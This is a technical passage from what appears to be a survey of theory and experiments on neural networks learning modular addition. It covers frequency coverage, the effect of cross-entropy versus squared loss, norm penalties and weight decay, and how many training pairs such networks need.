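where d runs over the nonzero differences between a wrong answer and the correct one, and the average is over the frequencies used. For p = 71, one frequency achieves 0.4% of γ*. For p = 23, one frequency achieves 3.5%, but frequencies 1 and 5 together achieve 40% with only 12 neurons.

Using several frequencies helps because a wrong answer that is close to the correct one on one circle is usually far away on another. The number needed for a good margin grows slowly with p. If we choose K frequencies at random, then for a given d the expected average of their cosines is slightly below zero, and by Hoeffding's inequality the average exceeds 1/2 with probability at most e^(−K/8). There are (p−1)/2 values of d to check, since d and −d give the same cosine. So if K is larger than 8 log((p−1)/2), some choice of K frequencies keeps the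 average gap at 1/2 or more for every d, which gives about half of γ*. For p = 1,009, 50 of the 504 frequencies are enough, and for p = 1,000,003, 105 of the 500,001 are enough.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) predict the same logarithmic growth in the number of features that trained networks learn, provided the networks have trainable embeddings or more than one hidden layer. The calculation above shows only that so few frequencies can suffice, not that training selects a small set.

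### Purity is more robust than coverage

Theorem 7 does not describe the best network when there are fewer than 3(p−1) neurons, but the proof's bound on the average class-weighted margin, γ* times the sum of the cubed norms, holds at every width. If a network reaches 97% of γ*, its neurons, weighted by their cubed norms, must average at least 97% of the best value for a single neuron. A neuron that splits its energy 90 to 10 between two frequencies achieves only 89%, so neurons at least that mixed can hold at most about a quarter of the total weight.

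Omitting a frequency, by contrast, lowers the margin only slightly. For p = 71, a network that omits one of the 35 frequencies and uses six equal neurons for each of the others still reaches 97% of γ*. A margin close to the maximum is therefore good evidence that each neuron uses a single frequency, but weak evidence that no frequency is missing.

For much narrower networks, even the argument for purity becomes weak, because at 40% of γ* the bound allows most of the weight to be in mixed neurons.

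### The price of tied inputs

Proposition 4.2 of He and colleagues, in their paper on modular addition, gives the logits of a balanced quadratic network with tied inputs. It assumes that every frequency has N aligned neurons and that the sums of e^(2iφ) and e^(4iφ) vanish within each frequency. It also assumes that the square of the input amplitude times the output amplitude has the same value r in every neuron. (The paper squares the output amplitude instead, evidently a slip.) The logit for c is then

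(rN/2) · (−1 + (p/2)[c = a+b] + (p/4)[c = 2a] + (p/4)[c = 2b]),

where each bracket is 1 if the equation holds modulo p and 0 otherwise. For p = 23 and a ≠ b, the logits have these values in units of rN/2. The last column gives the corresponding logits for untied inputs with balanced phases.

| Answer | Tied | Untied |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 10.5 | 11 |
| 2a and 2b | 4.75 | −0.5 |
| all others | −1 | −0.5 |

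Tying the inputs halves the gap between the correct answer's score and the highest score among the wrong answers, from 11.5 to 5.75. If a = b, the false peaks coincide with the true one, and the tied network assigns a score of 22 to the correct answer and −1 to every other answer.

The number of neurons enters the formula only through the product rN. Balancing the phases requires only three neurons per frequency, with input phases 0, π/3 and 2π/3. Once the phases are balanced, doubling the number of neurons has the same effect as doubling r. Neither lowers the false peaks relative to the true one, but the softmax suppresses the false peaks when rN is larger. The proposition bounds the total error in the probabilities by p·exp(−rNp/8), which for p = 23 falls below 1% when rN is about 2.7.

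The later paper by He and colleagues on general groups gives the same formula for a network with untied inputs, with false peaks at the squares of the two elements. But it also reports that, in a network of 1,024 neurons trained on the 15-element group Z_3 ⊕ Z_5, each neuron's two input phases are independent and uniform. With independent phases, the waves 2A−C and 2B−C average to zero and the false peaks disappear. The formula would be right if each neuron's two input phases were equal, as they are with tied inputs.

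### Fewer frequencies or uneven phases at a fixed budget

An appendix to He and colleagues' paper on modular addition measures how much diversity is worth when the number of neurons is fixed. All the networks have 128 neurons with r = 1, and the authors appear to have set the weights by formula instead of training them. One test restricts the frequencies and keeps the phases uniform. For each number of frequencies, the loss is an average over every possible choice:

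| Frequencies used | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.029 |
| 8 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| all | 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

A network with only one frequency is especially weak when its inputs are tied. Its signal on the entry (a, b) is proportional to cos²(πk(a−b)/p), which for p = 23 falls to 0.5% of its maximum on the worst pairs. Another frequency is usually strong on the entries where the first is weak.

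The other test uses every frequency but draws the phases from only part of the circle:

| Range of input phases | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4π | 4.82 |
| 0 to 0.8π | 0.002 |
| 0 to 1.2π | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0 to 1.6π | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0 to 2π | 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The loss is higher for a phase range of 1.6π than for 1.2π, although the range is wider. Proposition 4.2 suggests that this is because the largest noise term depends on the average of e^(2iφ), whose size is 0.16 for phases spread evenly over 1.2π and 0.19 over 1.6π. The average would be zero for phases spread evenly over exactly half the circle.

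These losses measure confidence at a fixed weight scale. They support the claim that covering every frequency is efficient, as the maximum-margin theorem does under its own norm. They do not show that accuracy requires every frequency, since four frequencies already bring the loss down to 0.029 and larger weights could reduce it further.

### Random phases

Trained neurons do not form exact groups of six. If their phases are random, the noise cancels only approximately, so the network must be wide enough for the signal to dominate.

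If an untied network has N neurons of amplitude 1 for each frequency, with independent random input phases, the expected gap between the correct logit and any wrong one is Np/4. The sizes in the table of waves give this gap a standard deviation of about √(Np), so the expected gap is about √(Np)/4 standard deviations. For p = 71 and 280 neurons, N is 8 and the expected gap is about 6 standard deviations, so an error anywhere in the table is unlikely. For p = 23 and 512 neurons, the expected gap is about 8 standard deviations.

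Np is roughly twice the total width, so accuracy depends mainly on the total number of neurons and not on how many share a frequency. Noise also averages out across frequencies. If all the neurons had the same frequency, the nearest wrong answer would score only slightly below the correct one, and reaching 6 standard deviations at p = 71 would take roughly 70,000 neurons. Covering every frequency therefore reduces the width needed when phases are random.

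### Does training cover every frequency?

In He and colleagues' ReLU network for p = 23, the 512 neurons covered all 11 frequencies, with about 47 neurons for each. They write that a large width makes the mechanism easier to interpret but is not required for successful training. The other runs on addition were also wide. The quadratic network of Morwani and colleagues had nearly twice 4(p−1) neurons, those of Kumar and Sankaranarayanan had more than four times as many, and the run with four summands had exactly the width in its theorem. None of these runs systematically tests narrow networks, which would require training at a series of widths for one prime, some of them below 3(p−1).

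A theorem about training allows a prediction. In their paper on general groups, He and colleagues prove that if the group is commutative, meaning that order does not matter, each quadratic neuron with a uniformly random starting direction is equally likely to end up with any of the nontrivial irreps. In the small-logit regime the neurons train almost independently, so the choice of frequencies resembles repeated throws of a fair die with K = (p−1)/2 sides. With M neurons, the expected number of missing frequencies is K(1 − 1/K)^M. For p = 71, this gives:

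| Width | Expected missing frequencies |
|---|---|
| 35 | 12.7 |
| 100 | 1.9 |
| 210 | 0.08 |
| 280 | 0.01 |
| 500 | 0.00002 |

So the coverage in the wide runs is what we would expect if neurons learned their frequencies independently, with no tendency to avoid those learned by others. The table also predicts that narrower networks will miss some frequencies, even though every neuron in them is pure. Each neuron's frequency depends on its own starting weights, not on the frequencies of other neurons. For tied inputs, the paper on modular addition proves that if all frequencies in a neuron start at the same size, the one with the smallest initial phase misalignment becomes dominant.

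If each neuron's frequency is chosen independently, the width must grow like p log p to cover every frequency with high probability. At p = 10,007, a network with 4(p−1) = 40,024 neurons would miss between one and two frequencies on average, even though that width is more than enough for a maximum-margin network to exist.

The prediction depends on the small-logit approximation. The group paper also divides training into two stages. The directions of the neurons' weights change only in the first stage, and the second changes only their scales, so a frequency missing after the first stage can never appear. Under ordinary training, neurons interact once the logits grow, and the remaining errors might push some neurons towards missing frequencies.

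### A network that settles on one circle

Coverage can also fail for reasons other than too few neurons. In *Beyond Neural Collapse*, Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained a ReLU network on addition modulo 97. Unlike the networks in the theorems, it first maps each number to a learned embedding vector. They report that the output weights have effective rank 2, meaning the weight vectors of the 97 answers lie almost in a plane. Plots of the two main directions of variation show these vectors and the embeddings arranged on circles.

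If the output weights form one evenly spaced circle, every neuron's output vector has the same frequency. The single-frequency prediction then holds in the output layer, but coverage fails because only one of the 48 frequencies is present. The evidence is the plots and the stated rank. A plot of two directions would show a circle even if other directions contained weaker frequencies, so the conclusion depends on the rank. The paper gives no measured spectrum to support that rank, and it does not report the width or the training settings.

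To explain the circle, Tan and colleagues compare it with a simplex, an arrangement of 97 vectors that spans 96 dimensions and has the same angle between every pair. Theories of neural collapse, a pattern seen late in the training of many classifiers, predict a simplex. The circle uses one frequency, while a simplex uses all 48 at equal strength, so the cosines between any two different answers add up to the same value.

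The training objective penalizes the nuclear norm of the output weights, the sum of their singular values. This penalty comes from weight decay on two matrices whose product forms the output weights. With unit vectors, the nuclear norm is 13.9 for the circle and 96.5 for the simplex, a difference of 82.6. The simplex has a lower cross-entropy, by about 0.24 in the example, so the circle has the lower total objective once the penalty coefficient λ exceeds 0.24/82.6, or about 0.003.

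This calculation shows that the circle beats the simplex, but it omits the solutions between them. Two suitably chosen frequencies of equal strength have a nuclear norm of 19.7 and about half the circle's disadvantage in cross-entropy. At λ = 0.01, the total objective is 3.95 for one frequency, 3.89 for two and 4.55 for the simplex. One frequency beats two only when λ is above about 0.02. The network in this example also has little confidence, since the circle gives the correct answer a probability of only 2.2%.

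Tan and colleagues also propose a mechanism that would keep other frequencies out. The gradient that reaches the last hidden layer is always a linear combination of the output weight vectors. If those vectors lie in a plane, so does the gradient. The embeddings then receive no signal in other directions, and weight decay shrinks their existing components there. This explains how a single circle could persist, but the analysis assumes the plane and does not derive it.

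The last step, from the plane to evenly spaced embeddings, has a more serious problem. It models the input to the output layer as the sum of two vectors, one for each operand. No linear readout of such a sum can get the whole table right, by the same averaging argument that rules out linear activations. With evenly spaced embeddings, the sum points directly away from the correct answer on 48 of every 97 entries, because the factor cos(2πk(a−b)/p) is negative there. The derivation treats this factor as always positive. The real network avoids the problem only through its ReLU, which the model leaves out.

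## Cross-entropy and squared loss

The results on width mainly concern whether a network answers correctly and by what margin, and cross-entropy falls as either improves. Squared loss is stricter because it sets a target value for every logit. The two losses have different optima, but training with either moves small weights in the same direction.

### What each loss rewards

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the cross-entropy. Several papers give squared loss the same property by centering the logits and the one-hot target, which means subtracting each one's mean over all p answers. The centered target is 1 − 1/p for the correct answer and −1/p for the others. The loss on one table entry is half the sum of the squared differences between the centered logits and the centered target.

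Suppose that all the wrong answers tie and the correct logit exceeds them by a gap g. The cross-entropy is log(1 + (p−1)e^(−g)), and the centered squared loss is ½(1 − 1/p)(g − 1)². For p = 71 they take these values:

| Gap | Cross-entropy | Centered squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.26 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 3.29 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 39.9 |

Cross-entropy keeps falling as the gap grows, while squared loss reaches its minimum at a gap of 1. At that gap, the softmax gives the correct answer a probability of only 3.7%.

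Squared loss also penalizes structure among the wrong answers. A balanced quadratic network with tied inputs has false peaks at 2a and 2b. It still classifies every entry correctly, and its cross-entropy tends to zero as its weights grow. Its squared loss cannot do the same. For one frequency, let S be the strength of the true wave relative to the target. Each of the two false waves then has strength S/2, so the share of the squared loss that remains is at least

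(1 − S)² + 2(S/2)².

The minimum is 1/3, at S = 2/3. Extra neurons do not lower it, because every tied single-frequency neuron produces the true and false waves in the same proportion.

A tied quadratic network can fit the target exactly if some neurons mix frequencies. A pair of neurons can act linearly because (s + δ)² − (s − δ)² = 4δs. Such pairs can cancel the false waves if their input weights have frequency 2k plus a constant and their output weights have frequency k. So with tied inputs, the single-frequency prediction is compatible with cross-entropy approaching zero but not with zero squared loss.

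Networks can also reach perfect accuracy in practice with a sizable squared loss. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) constructs networks with a cubic activation for tasks such as 2a⁴b + a²b² + 3ab³ modulo 97. These networks get every entry right with a mean squared loss of about 0.0077. If that mean runs over all 97 outputs, a network that outputs only zeros would have a loss of 0.0103, so the constructed networks still have about three quarters of that loss.

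The two losses also differ in how many frequencies the network needs. The centered target is 2/p times the sum of cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p) over all frequencies, so each frequency accounts for an equal share of the squared loss, and zero squared loss requires all of them, whatever the activation. For p = 71, six untied neurons of one frequency are enough to get the whole table right, but they remove only 1/35 of the squared loss.

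### The same first step

The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the softmax probabilities minus the one-hot target. When the logits are small, every probability is close to 1/p, so the gradient is close to 1/p minus the one-hot target. The gradient of the centered squared loss is the centered logits minus the centered target, which is also close to 1/p minus the one-hot target when the logits are small.

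To see how long the agreement lasts, write z(c) for the logits on one entry, z̄ for their mean over the p answers, and Var(z) for their variance. Then

cross-entropy = log p − (z(a+b) − z̄) + ½Var(z) + higher-order terms,

squared loss = ½(1 − 1/p) − (z(a+b) − z̄) + (p/2)Var(z).

The second line is exact. He et al. derive the first line up to its linear term in their paper on modular addition. They conclude that lowering cross-entropy at this stage amounts to raising the average of z(a+b) − z̄ over the table. This average is (p−1)/p times the class-weighted margin from the maximum-margin proof.

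*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) splits squared loss in a similar way, into a constant, minus the utility, plus a term quadratic in the network's output. Neither paper makes the comparison with cross-entropy, but it takes only one line. For one-hot inputs, the utility is the table average of z(a+b) − z̄, which He and colleagues call the average margin. The largest utility of a neuron of length 1 is √(2/(27p³)), which is exactly (p−1)/p times γ*.

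In a quadratic network, the linear term scales as the third power of the weights and the variance term as the sixth. Shrinking the initial weights therefore makes the early gradients under the two losses as similar as we like.

### How a neuron chooses its frequency under either loss

Since only the linear term matters at first, results about the small-logit regime should hold for both losses. The dynamics that He and colleagues derive for tied inputs are an example. For one frequency in one neuron, let α be the input amplitude, β the output amplitude and D = 2φ − ψ the misalignment between the input phase φ and the output phase ψ. Up to a constant factor in time, training follows

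dα/dt = 2αβ cos D,

dβ/dt = α² cos D,

dD/dt = −(4β + α²/β) sin D.

(The paper has a minus sign inside the last bracket, but its separate equations for φ and ψ give a plus.) The frequencies in a neuron do not affect one another at this stage. A frequency with larger amplitudes and a smaller misalignment grows faster, and its lead over the others widens.

A neuron's weights need to grow only a little for it to align. The equations keep α²β sin D constant, and the neuron's contribution to the logits is proportional to α²β. If a neuron starts a quarter turn out of alignment with α = β, then by the time D has fallen to about 0.01 radians, α²β is 100 times its starting value, but β has grown only 3.7-fold. The logits are still negligible at that point if the initial weights are small enough.

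This supports the predictions of single-frequency neurons and phase alignment under squared loss as well as cross-entropy. He and colleagues bound the approximation errors only for cross-entropy, so the result for squared loss isn't quite a theorem.

The analysis by Kunin and colleagues assumes squared loss, a quadratic activation, untied inputs, the full table and initial weights that shrink towards zero. It uses the same cyclic-shift encoding as Marchetti and colleagues, which includes the one-hot code as a special case. The proof that the simplified dynamics match gradient flow, the continuous-time version of gradient descent, covers only a simpler class of networks. For modular addition, the paper supports the match with simulations.

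### Why the agreement does not last

The linear term has no maximum, since scaling up the weights always increases it. The rest of the loss stops or redirects this growth, and its variance term is p times larger in squared loss than in cross-entropy. For p = 71, squared loss reaches zero at a gap of 1, where the linear approximation still predicts the cross-entropy to within 0.01. Training with squared loss can therefore finish while the logits are still in cross-entropy's small-logit regime.

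Under squared loss, a group of neurons can also fit a frequency exactly. Kunin and colleagues show that once this happens, the frequency disappears from the utility of the neurons that are still small, which should help a narrow network cover every frequency. But the proof assumes that all the neurons in a group activate together, and an exact fit needs at least six of them. Under cross-entropy, no frequency is ever fitted exactly, because widening the gap between the correct logit and the others always lowers the loss.

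Memorizing and sinusoidal networks that fit the data exactly both have zero squared loss. Which one training produces therefore depends on the path of training or on a penalty.

With the L_{2,3} penalty, the two losses do favor the same networks. If we add a small multiple of Σ_i ‖ω_i‖³ to the centered squared loss and let the multiple go to zero, the global minimizers approach the exact fits with the smallest such sum. An exact fit has a margin of 1 on every entry, so its normalized margin is 1/Σ_i ‖ω_i‖³, which is largest when the sum is smallest. A maximum-margin network becomes an exact fit when we rescale it, because its margins are all equal and, for each input, its wrong answers have equal outputs. The conclusions of Theorem 7 therefore also hold for squared loss with this penalty. Like the original theorem, this argument covers only global minimizers.

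### Gromov's explicit network

Gromov's *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives the earliest explicit solution for a quadratic network, designed for squared loss. The network has untied inputs and no biases, and every weight vector is a cosine. Frequencies repeat across neurons. The phases are aligned but otherwise random, so the noise cancels only approximately at any finite width.

The printed weights need rescaling to fit the target. With amplitudes of 1 and Gromov's normalization, the peak at the correct answer has height 1/(4p) instead of 1. This does not affect accuracy, but it leaves almost all of the squared error. Multiplying every weight by (4p)^(1/3), about 7.3 for p = 97, raises the peak to 1.

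Random phases are also an inefficient way to reduce squared loss. An aligned neuron with amplitudes of 1 contributes 1/2 to the true wave, and the squared sizes of its eight noise waves add up to 2. With n such neurons per frequency, the true wave has size n/2 and the noise has an average squared size of 2n. At the best overall scale, the average share of the squared loss that remains is

8/(n + 8).

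For p = 71 and 280 neurons, n is 8 and half the loss remains, even though the network is unlikely to get any entry in the table wrong. Reducing the remaining share to 1% would take nearly 28,000 neurons. Six neurons per frequency with the right phases reduce the loss to zero.

Training appears to find better phases than random ones. Gromov trained networks on about half the table with full-batch gradient descent, squared loss and no regularization. The networks grokked, and their weights became periodic. The differences between the output phase and the sum of the input phases clustered around zero, more tightly with AdamW than with gradient descent. The trained networks reached perfect accuracy at a smaller width than the explicit solution. In the example Gromov plots, the explicit network has weak extra peaks that the trained one lacks.

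The weights were not perfectly pure, since under AdamW their average inverse participation ratio stayed below that of the explicit solution. Gromov reports that more training and more data narrow the difference.

These runs show that neither cross-entropy nor a norm penalty is necessary for periodic weights. However, the runs may be close to the small-logit regime. Gromov's initial weights are standard normal, but the network divides its output by 2p times the width. At p = 97 and width 500, the initial outputs have a typical size of 0.0008.

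### Tian's exact solutions

Gromov's construction is exact only in the limit of infinite width. In *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets* (2025), Yuandong Tian constructs exact solutions with finite width. The theory assumes a quadratic activation, untied inputs, centered squared loss and the full table of an Abelian group, in which the order of the two elements being combined does not matter.

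Tian writes each weight vector in terms of its Fourier coefficients. The loss then depends on the weights only through certain sums over the neurons. Each term is a product of three coefficients, two from the input weights and one from the output weights. The loss is zero if the sums for the true waves equal 1 and the others equal 0.

Placing two networks side by side adds these sums together. Pairing every neuron of one network with every neuron of the other, and multiplying the coefficients of each pair, multiplies the sums. So if one small network makes some of the unwanted sums zero and another makes the rest zero, pairing them this way makes all of the unwanted sums zero.

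Six neurons can fit a single frequency exactly. They are the product of a set of three neurons and a set of two. In the set of three, one neuron has both input phases equal to 0, one has both equal to 2π/3, and one has both equal to 4π/3. This set cancels all the noise except the waves that cause the false peaks at 2a and 2b. In the set of two, one neuron has both input phases equal to 0 and the other has phases π/2 and −π/2. This set cancels the remaining waves. The product is the same six-neuron group as in the section on width, apart from sign changes that the square removes.

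In one experiment, Tian trained networks of 20 neurons on addition modulo 7 and changed only the loss. With the full squared loss, exactly six neurons per frequency remained in the plotted solution. When Tian removed the term that penalizes the waves behind the false peaks, exactly three remained. The number of neurons per frequency therefore depends on which errors the loss penalizes.

Exact solutions can also use fewer than six neurons per frequency on average. A group of four can cancel everything except a wave that depends on c alone, which acts like a bias on the logits. A six-neuron group of another frequency can supply the opposite bias. The squares of its six summed inputs add up to a constant, so adding the same vector to all six output weights shifts the logits equally on every entry. With one six-neuron group and four neurons for every other frequency, the total is 2p neurons,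 compared with 3(p−1) for a maximum-margin network. For p = 71, this is 142 instead of 210.

This saving violates the single-frequency prediction, because the output weights of the six-neuron group must contain all the other frequencies, each with about 0.71 times the amplitude of the group's own frequency. The purity of the output weights is therefore 4/(p+1), or 0.056 for p = 71, although the neurons' input weights are still perfect cosines.

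Tian compared these constructions with trained networks of 512 neurons. The runs used Adam, squared loss, ordinary weight decay and 90% of the table, with five random seeds for each prime. In all of them, every frequency had four or six neurons. About 95% of these groups factored into the smaller pieces of the theory, and the factored groups divided as follows:

| p | Four neurons | Six neurons, supplying a bias | Six neurons, other predicted form | Unmatched |
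|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 47.1% | 11.3% | 39.8% | 1.8% |
| 71 | 72.6% | 4.0% | 21.1% | 2.3% |
| 127 | 83.0% | 2.3% | 14.1% | 0.7% |

The percentages are shares of the groups within a network, so they do not mean that 95% of the networks matched in full. For p = 127, about 1.4 of the 63 groups in each network supplied a bias on average, close to the one the construction requires. The match is strong evidence that training finds these exact solutions, including their impure neurons.

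The theory does not fully explain why training avoids memorization. Tian constructs a memorizing network with one neuron for each of the p² entries, and its centered squared loss is also zero. If one exact solution is the product of another and a further factor, a zero-loss path connects them, and Tian argues that weight decay then favors the one with fewer neurons. Tian leaves open whether such a path connects the memorizing network to a sinusoidal one.

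### Comparing training runs

The closest comparison between the two losses is at p = 71, where Morwani and colleagues trained an untied quadratic network of 500 neurons with cross-entropy, and Tian trained one of 512 neurons with squared loss. Every frequency appeared in both sets of runs. The main difference is that the cross-entropy network had about 14 neurons per frequency, whereas Tian's had four or six, so only about 160 of its neurons remained in use.

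The loss is probably not the main reason for this difference. Morwani and colleagues used gradient descent, the full table and an L_{2,3} penalty, which stays the same however many neurons share a frequency's total. Ordinary weight decay favors fewer, larger neurons. He and colleagues' ReLU network is even harder to compare with Tian's, because its activation and tied inputs also differ.

Gromov writes that the periodic features do not depend on the loss, but the runs in his paper use squared loss. *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry* (2024) trains the same kind of quadratic network with cross-entropy, but it uses Adam and weight decay, so comparing it with Gromov's gradient descent runs would not isolate the effect of the loss either.

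A controlled test would be to train one quadratic network twice from identical, very small weights, changing only the loss. The small-logit calculation predicts that nearly every neuron would learn the same frequency in one run as in the other. With tied inputs, the two networks should later differ, because squared loss would still penalize the false peaks after every answer was correct.

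## The norm being penalized, weight decay and missing training pairs

The quadratic network of Morwani and colleagues kept more neurons per frequency than Tian's, probably because the penalties differed. Morwani and colleagues penalized the L_{2,3} norm, as their proof requires, while Tian used ordinary weight decay, which corresponds to an L2 penalty. Networks in practical use have ordinary weight decay or none, and they are rarely trained on every possible input. Both differences from the theorem's assumptions change what we can expect of the weights.

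### Splitting a fixed norm over several neurons

Suppose n neurons have equal length and homogeneity degree ν, and their L_{2,b} norm is 1. Each neuron then has length n^(−1/b), which multiplies its output by n^(−ν/b). If their useful outputs add up, the n neurons together produce

n · n^(−ν/b) = n^(1−ν/b)

times the output of a single neuron of length 1. For 100 neurons, the factor takes these values:

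| Activation | Degree ν | L2 norm (b = 2) | L_{2,3} norm (b = 3) | Length of the longest neuron (b → ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 1 | 4.6 | 100 |
| x² | 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 100 |
| x⁴ | 5 | 0.001 | 0.046 | 100 |

Splitting a neuron's work among several neurons leaves the normalized margin unchanged when b = ν, so the matching norm is L2 for ReLU and L_{2,3} for the quadratic activation. Under L2, splitting the work equally among n quadratic neurons divides the normalized margin by √n.

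The same matching appears during training. Early on, the relative growth rate of a quadratic neuron is proportional to its length. Ordinary weight decay shrinks all neurons at the same relative rate, so longer neurons still outgrow shorter ones. An L_{2,3} penalty shrinks each neuron at a relative rate proportional to its length, which removes this advantage. This may explain why so many more neurons per frequency remained under the L_{2,3} penalty.

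### What is left of the margin proof under L2

In one lemma, Morwani and colleagues cover both steps of the margin proof, finding the best single neurons and combining them. The first half, that any network with the largest average class-weighted margin consists entirely of optimal neurons, holds for every b. The second half, that these neurons can be mixed freely, requires b = ν.

For a quadratic network under L2, the first half still holds but is no longer useful, because the average is largest when one neuron has the entire norm, and one neuron cannot give the correct answer for every table entry. Changing the distribution over table entries or the weights on the wrong answers doesn't help, because the average is still a sum over neurons, so no certificate of this kind exists.

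A mismatch in the other direction does less harm. If b is greater than 3, the best quadratic networks use every neuron at equal length. The balanced groups of six neurons from the section on width can do this when the width is a multiple of 3(p−1), and the conclusions of Theorem 7 then still hold.

Under L2, the best network may omit frequencies. The table below compares quadratic networks for p = 23 with six equal neurons for each frequency they use. Margins are in multiples of γ*, the L_{2,3} maximum.

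| Frequencies used | Neurons | Margin at L_{2,3} norm 1 | Margin at L2 norm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.035 | 0.014 |
| 1 and 5 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.115 |
| 1, 5 and 8 | 18 | 0.62 | 0.145 |
| all 11 | 66 | 1 | 0.123 |

Among networks that attain γ*, those with six equal neurons per frequency have the smallest L2 norm, because the cancellation conditions limit each neuron to a sixth of its frequency's total. Three frequencies do better than eleven under L2, so at p = 23, no network that is optimal under L_{2,3} is optimal under L2.

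The difference grows with p. At p = 1,009, 50 of the 504 frequencies are enough for half of γ*, as calculated earlier. Under L2, the network with 50 frequencies has about 1.6 times the margin of the network with all 504. At p = 1,000,003, with 105 frequencies, the ratio is about 34. Frequency coverage therefore depends on the norm, at least for quadratic networks.

L2 also disadvantages memorization more than L_{2,3} does. At p = 71, the memorizing network's margin under L_{2,3} is 17% of the sinusoidal network's. Under L2 this falls to about 2.4%, because the memorizing network uses 10,082 neurons and the sinusoidal network uses 210.

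### Experiments with a mismatched norm

Tian's runs with 512 quadratic neurons and ordinary weight decay are the most detailed test of this combination. Every frequency survived, but an exact fit under squared loss requires all of them, regardless of the penalty. The calculation above is for cross-entropy, which does not require every frequency to be present.

Morwani and colleagues suggest that their results may transfer to other norms and architectures, but their modular-addition runs pair each activation with its matching norm. In the ReLU network, too, the neurons were spread almost evenly over the frequencies. This supports coverage for ReLU under L2 but does not test a mismatched activation and norm. Repeating their quadratic run with an L2 penalty would test that, and the margin calculation suggests looking for missing frequencies.

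### Training without any penalty

Cross-entropy favors large margins even without a penalty. By Lyu and Li's theorem, once the loss of a homogeneous network is low enough, the direction of its weights approaches a KKT point of the margin problem, which Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, write as

minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to a margin of at least 1 on every training pair,

where ‖θ‖ is the ordinary length of all the weights together.

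This does not satisfy the maximum-margin theorem's premise, which is that the network globally maximizes the margin under the L_{2,3} norm. For ReLU networks the matching norm is L2, but no theorem describes the ReLU networks that maximize the margin.

A KKT point need not contain any sinusoids. Start with the quadratic network that memorizes the full table with 2p² neurons. Subtract the mean from each weight vector and scale u, v and w to equal length. All entries still have the same margin and all wrong answers still tie. The first-order conditions require every weight vector to be a fixed positive multiple of the gradient of a weighted sum of the margins. If all margins have equal weight, the gradient for u at position a is proportional to

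Σ_b v(b) w(a+b).

When v and w are one-hot vectors minus their means, this sum is also a one-hot vector minus its mean, with its peak at the same position as u's. The same calculation works for v and w. The memorizing network is therefore a KKT point of the L2 problem, even though each weight vector's energy is split equally among all frequencies.

Gradient descent would probably leave such a point, since moving a little energy into one frequency increases a neuron's average margin. The KKT result alone cannot show this, so any argument that networks learn sinusoids without a penalty has to rest on an analysis of training or on experiments.

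Training on a computer may also stop short of the limit that the result describes. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) argue that unregularized training on grokking tasks leads to rounding errors in the softmax, which they call softmax collapse. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding e^(−g) to 1 has no effect once g exceeds about 16.6. If every wrong logit is at least that far below the correct one, the computer can assign the correct answer a probability of exactly 1. The loss on that pair and the part of the gradient that would raise the correct logit are then both zero.

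For the full table at p = 71, low loss is weak evidence about the normalized margin unless the margin before normalization is well above 12.8. Rounding starts to interfere when that margin reaches about 16.6, so ordinary 32-bit training has little room to approach the theoretical limit.

### How many training pairs are enough?

The margin proof needs the full addition table, both because its cancellations depend on it and because a network trained on only some of the pairs can fit them without learning addition. Mohamadi and colleagues studied how many pairs a quadratic network with untied inputs needs in two regimes.

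In the kernel regime, the weights have moved so little that the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. Its prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs, using a similarity measure that training does not change. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that networks in this regime generalize poorly on modular addition. If training uses fewer than Cp² pairs, for some constant C, the expected squared loss over the whole table is at least half that of a network that always outputs zero.

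The proof relies on symmetry. One-hot inputs and independent random weights contain no information about numerical order, so renaming the first operands, the second operands and the answers by three separate random permutations leaves the learning problem exactly as hard. A method with a fixed similarity measure would have to do well on all of these renamed tables. With a small training set, it has too few functions to combine to do this. Yet the same network can reach zero training error in this regime if it is wide enough, which would explain the initial overfitting.

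The lower bound is on squared loss, even when the network is trained with cross-entropy. Mohamadi and colleagues point out that the bound does not imply wrong answers, and they leave the question of accuracy open.

In the feature-learning regime, networks with small weights provably need less data to generalize. For squared loss, the task is recast as deciding whether c is the sum of a and b for a given triple (a, b, c). A network that fits the training triples exactly, with its largest weight nearly as small as possible, then needs only slightly more than p² of the p³ triples, up to logarithmic factors, whereas the kernel regime needs a constant fraction of all p³. For cross-entropy, about p^(5/3) of the p² pairs suffice if the weights stay bounded, the width is at most a constant times p, and the training margin reaches p.

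Mohamadi and colleagues tested the cross-entropy result with 2p^(5/3) training pairs, which is 41% of the table at p = 113 and 26% at p = 433. The networks generalized, though more slowly for larger primes, and their largest weights did not grow with p.

They write that their bound, combined with Lyu and Li's theorem, shows that gradient descent will eventually find a generalizing solution. This doesn't quite follow, because Lyu and Li guarantee only a KKT point under the L2 norm, while the bound requires a sufficiently large margin with bounded individual weights. The experiments, which used a tiny penalty on the largest weight, support the claim better than the theorems do.

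### A penalty on the largest weight

Mohamadi and colleagues chose this penalty, the ℓ∞ norm, partly because of how weight decay works in AdamW, where it is not simply an L2 penalty. They cite a 2024 result by Xie and Li that if AdamW converges when run on the full training set, it reaches a KKT point of the training loss under the constraint that no weight exceeds 1/λ in absolute value, where λ is the decay coefficient.

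Penalizing the ℓ∞ norm favors splitting neurons. Replacing one quadratic neuron with eight identical copies with half-sized weights leaves the output unchanged and halves the largest weight, but it increases the L2 norm.

The ℓ∞ norm also changes the best shape within a neuron. With v and w fixed, the average class-weighted margin is linear in u, so it is largest when every entry of u is at the positive or negative limit. A square wave therefore does better than a cosine of the same height and phase, and its purity is about 0.81 for large p. The bounds that Mohamadi and colleagues prove explain why such networks generalize, but not why their neurons would be pure sinusoids, although an explicit sinusoidal network shows that suitable weights exist.

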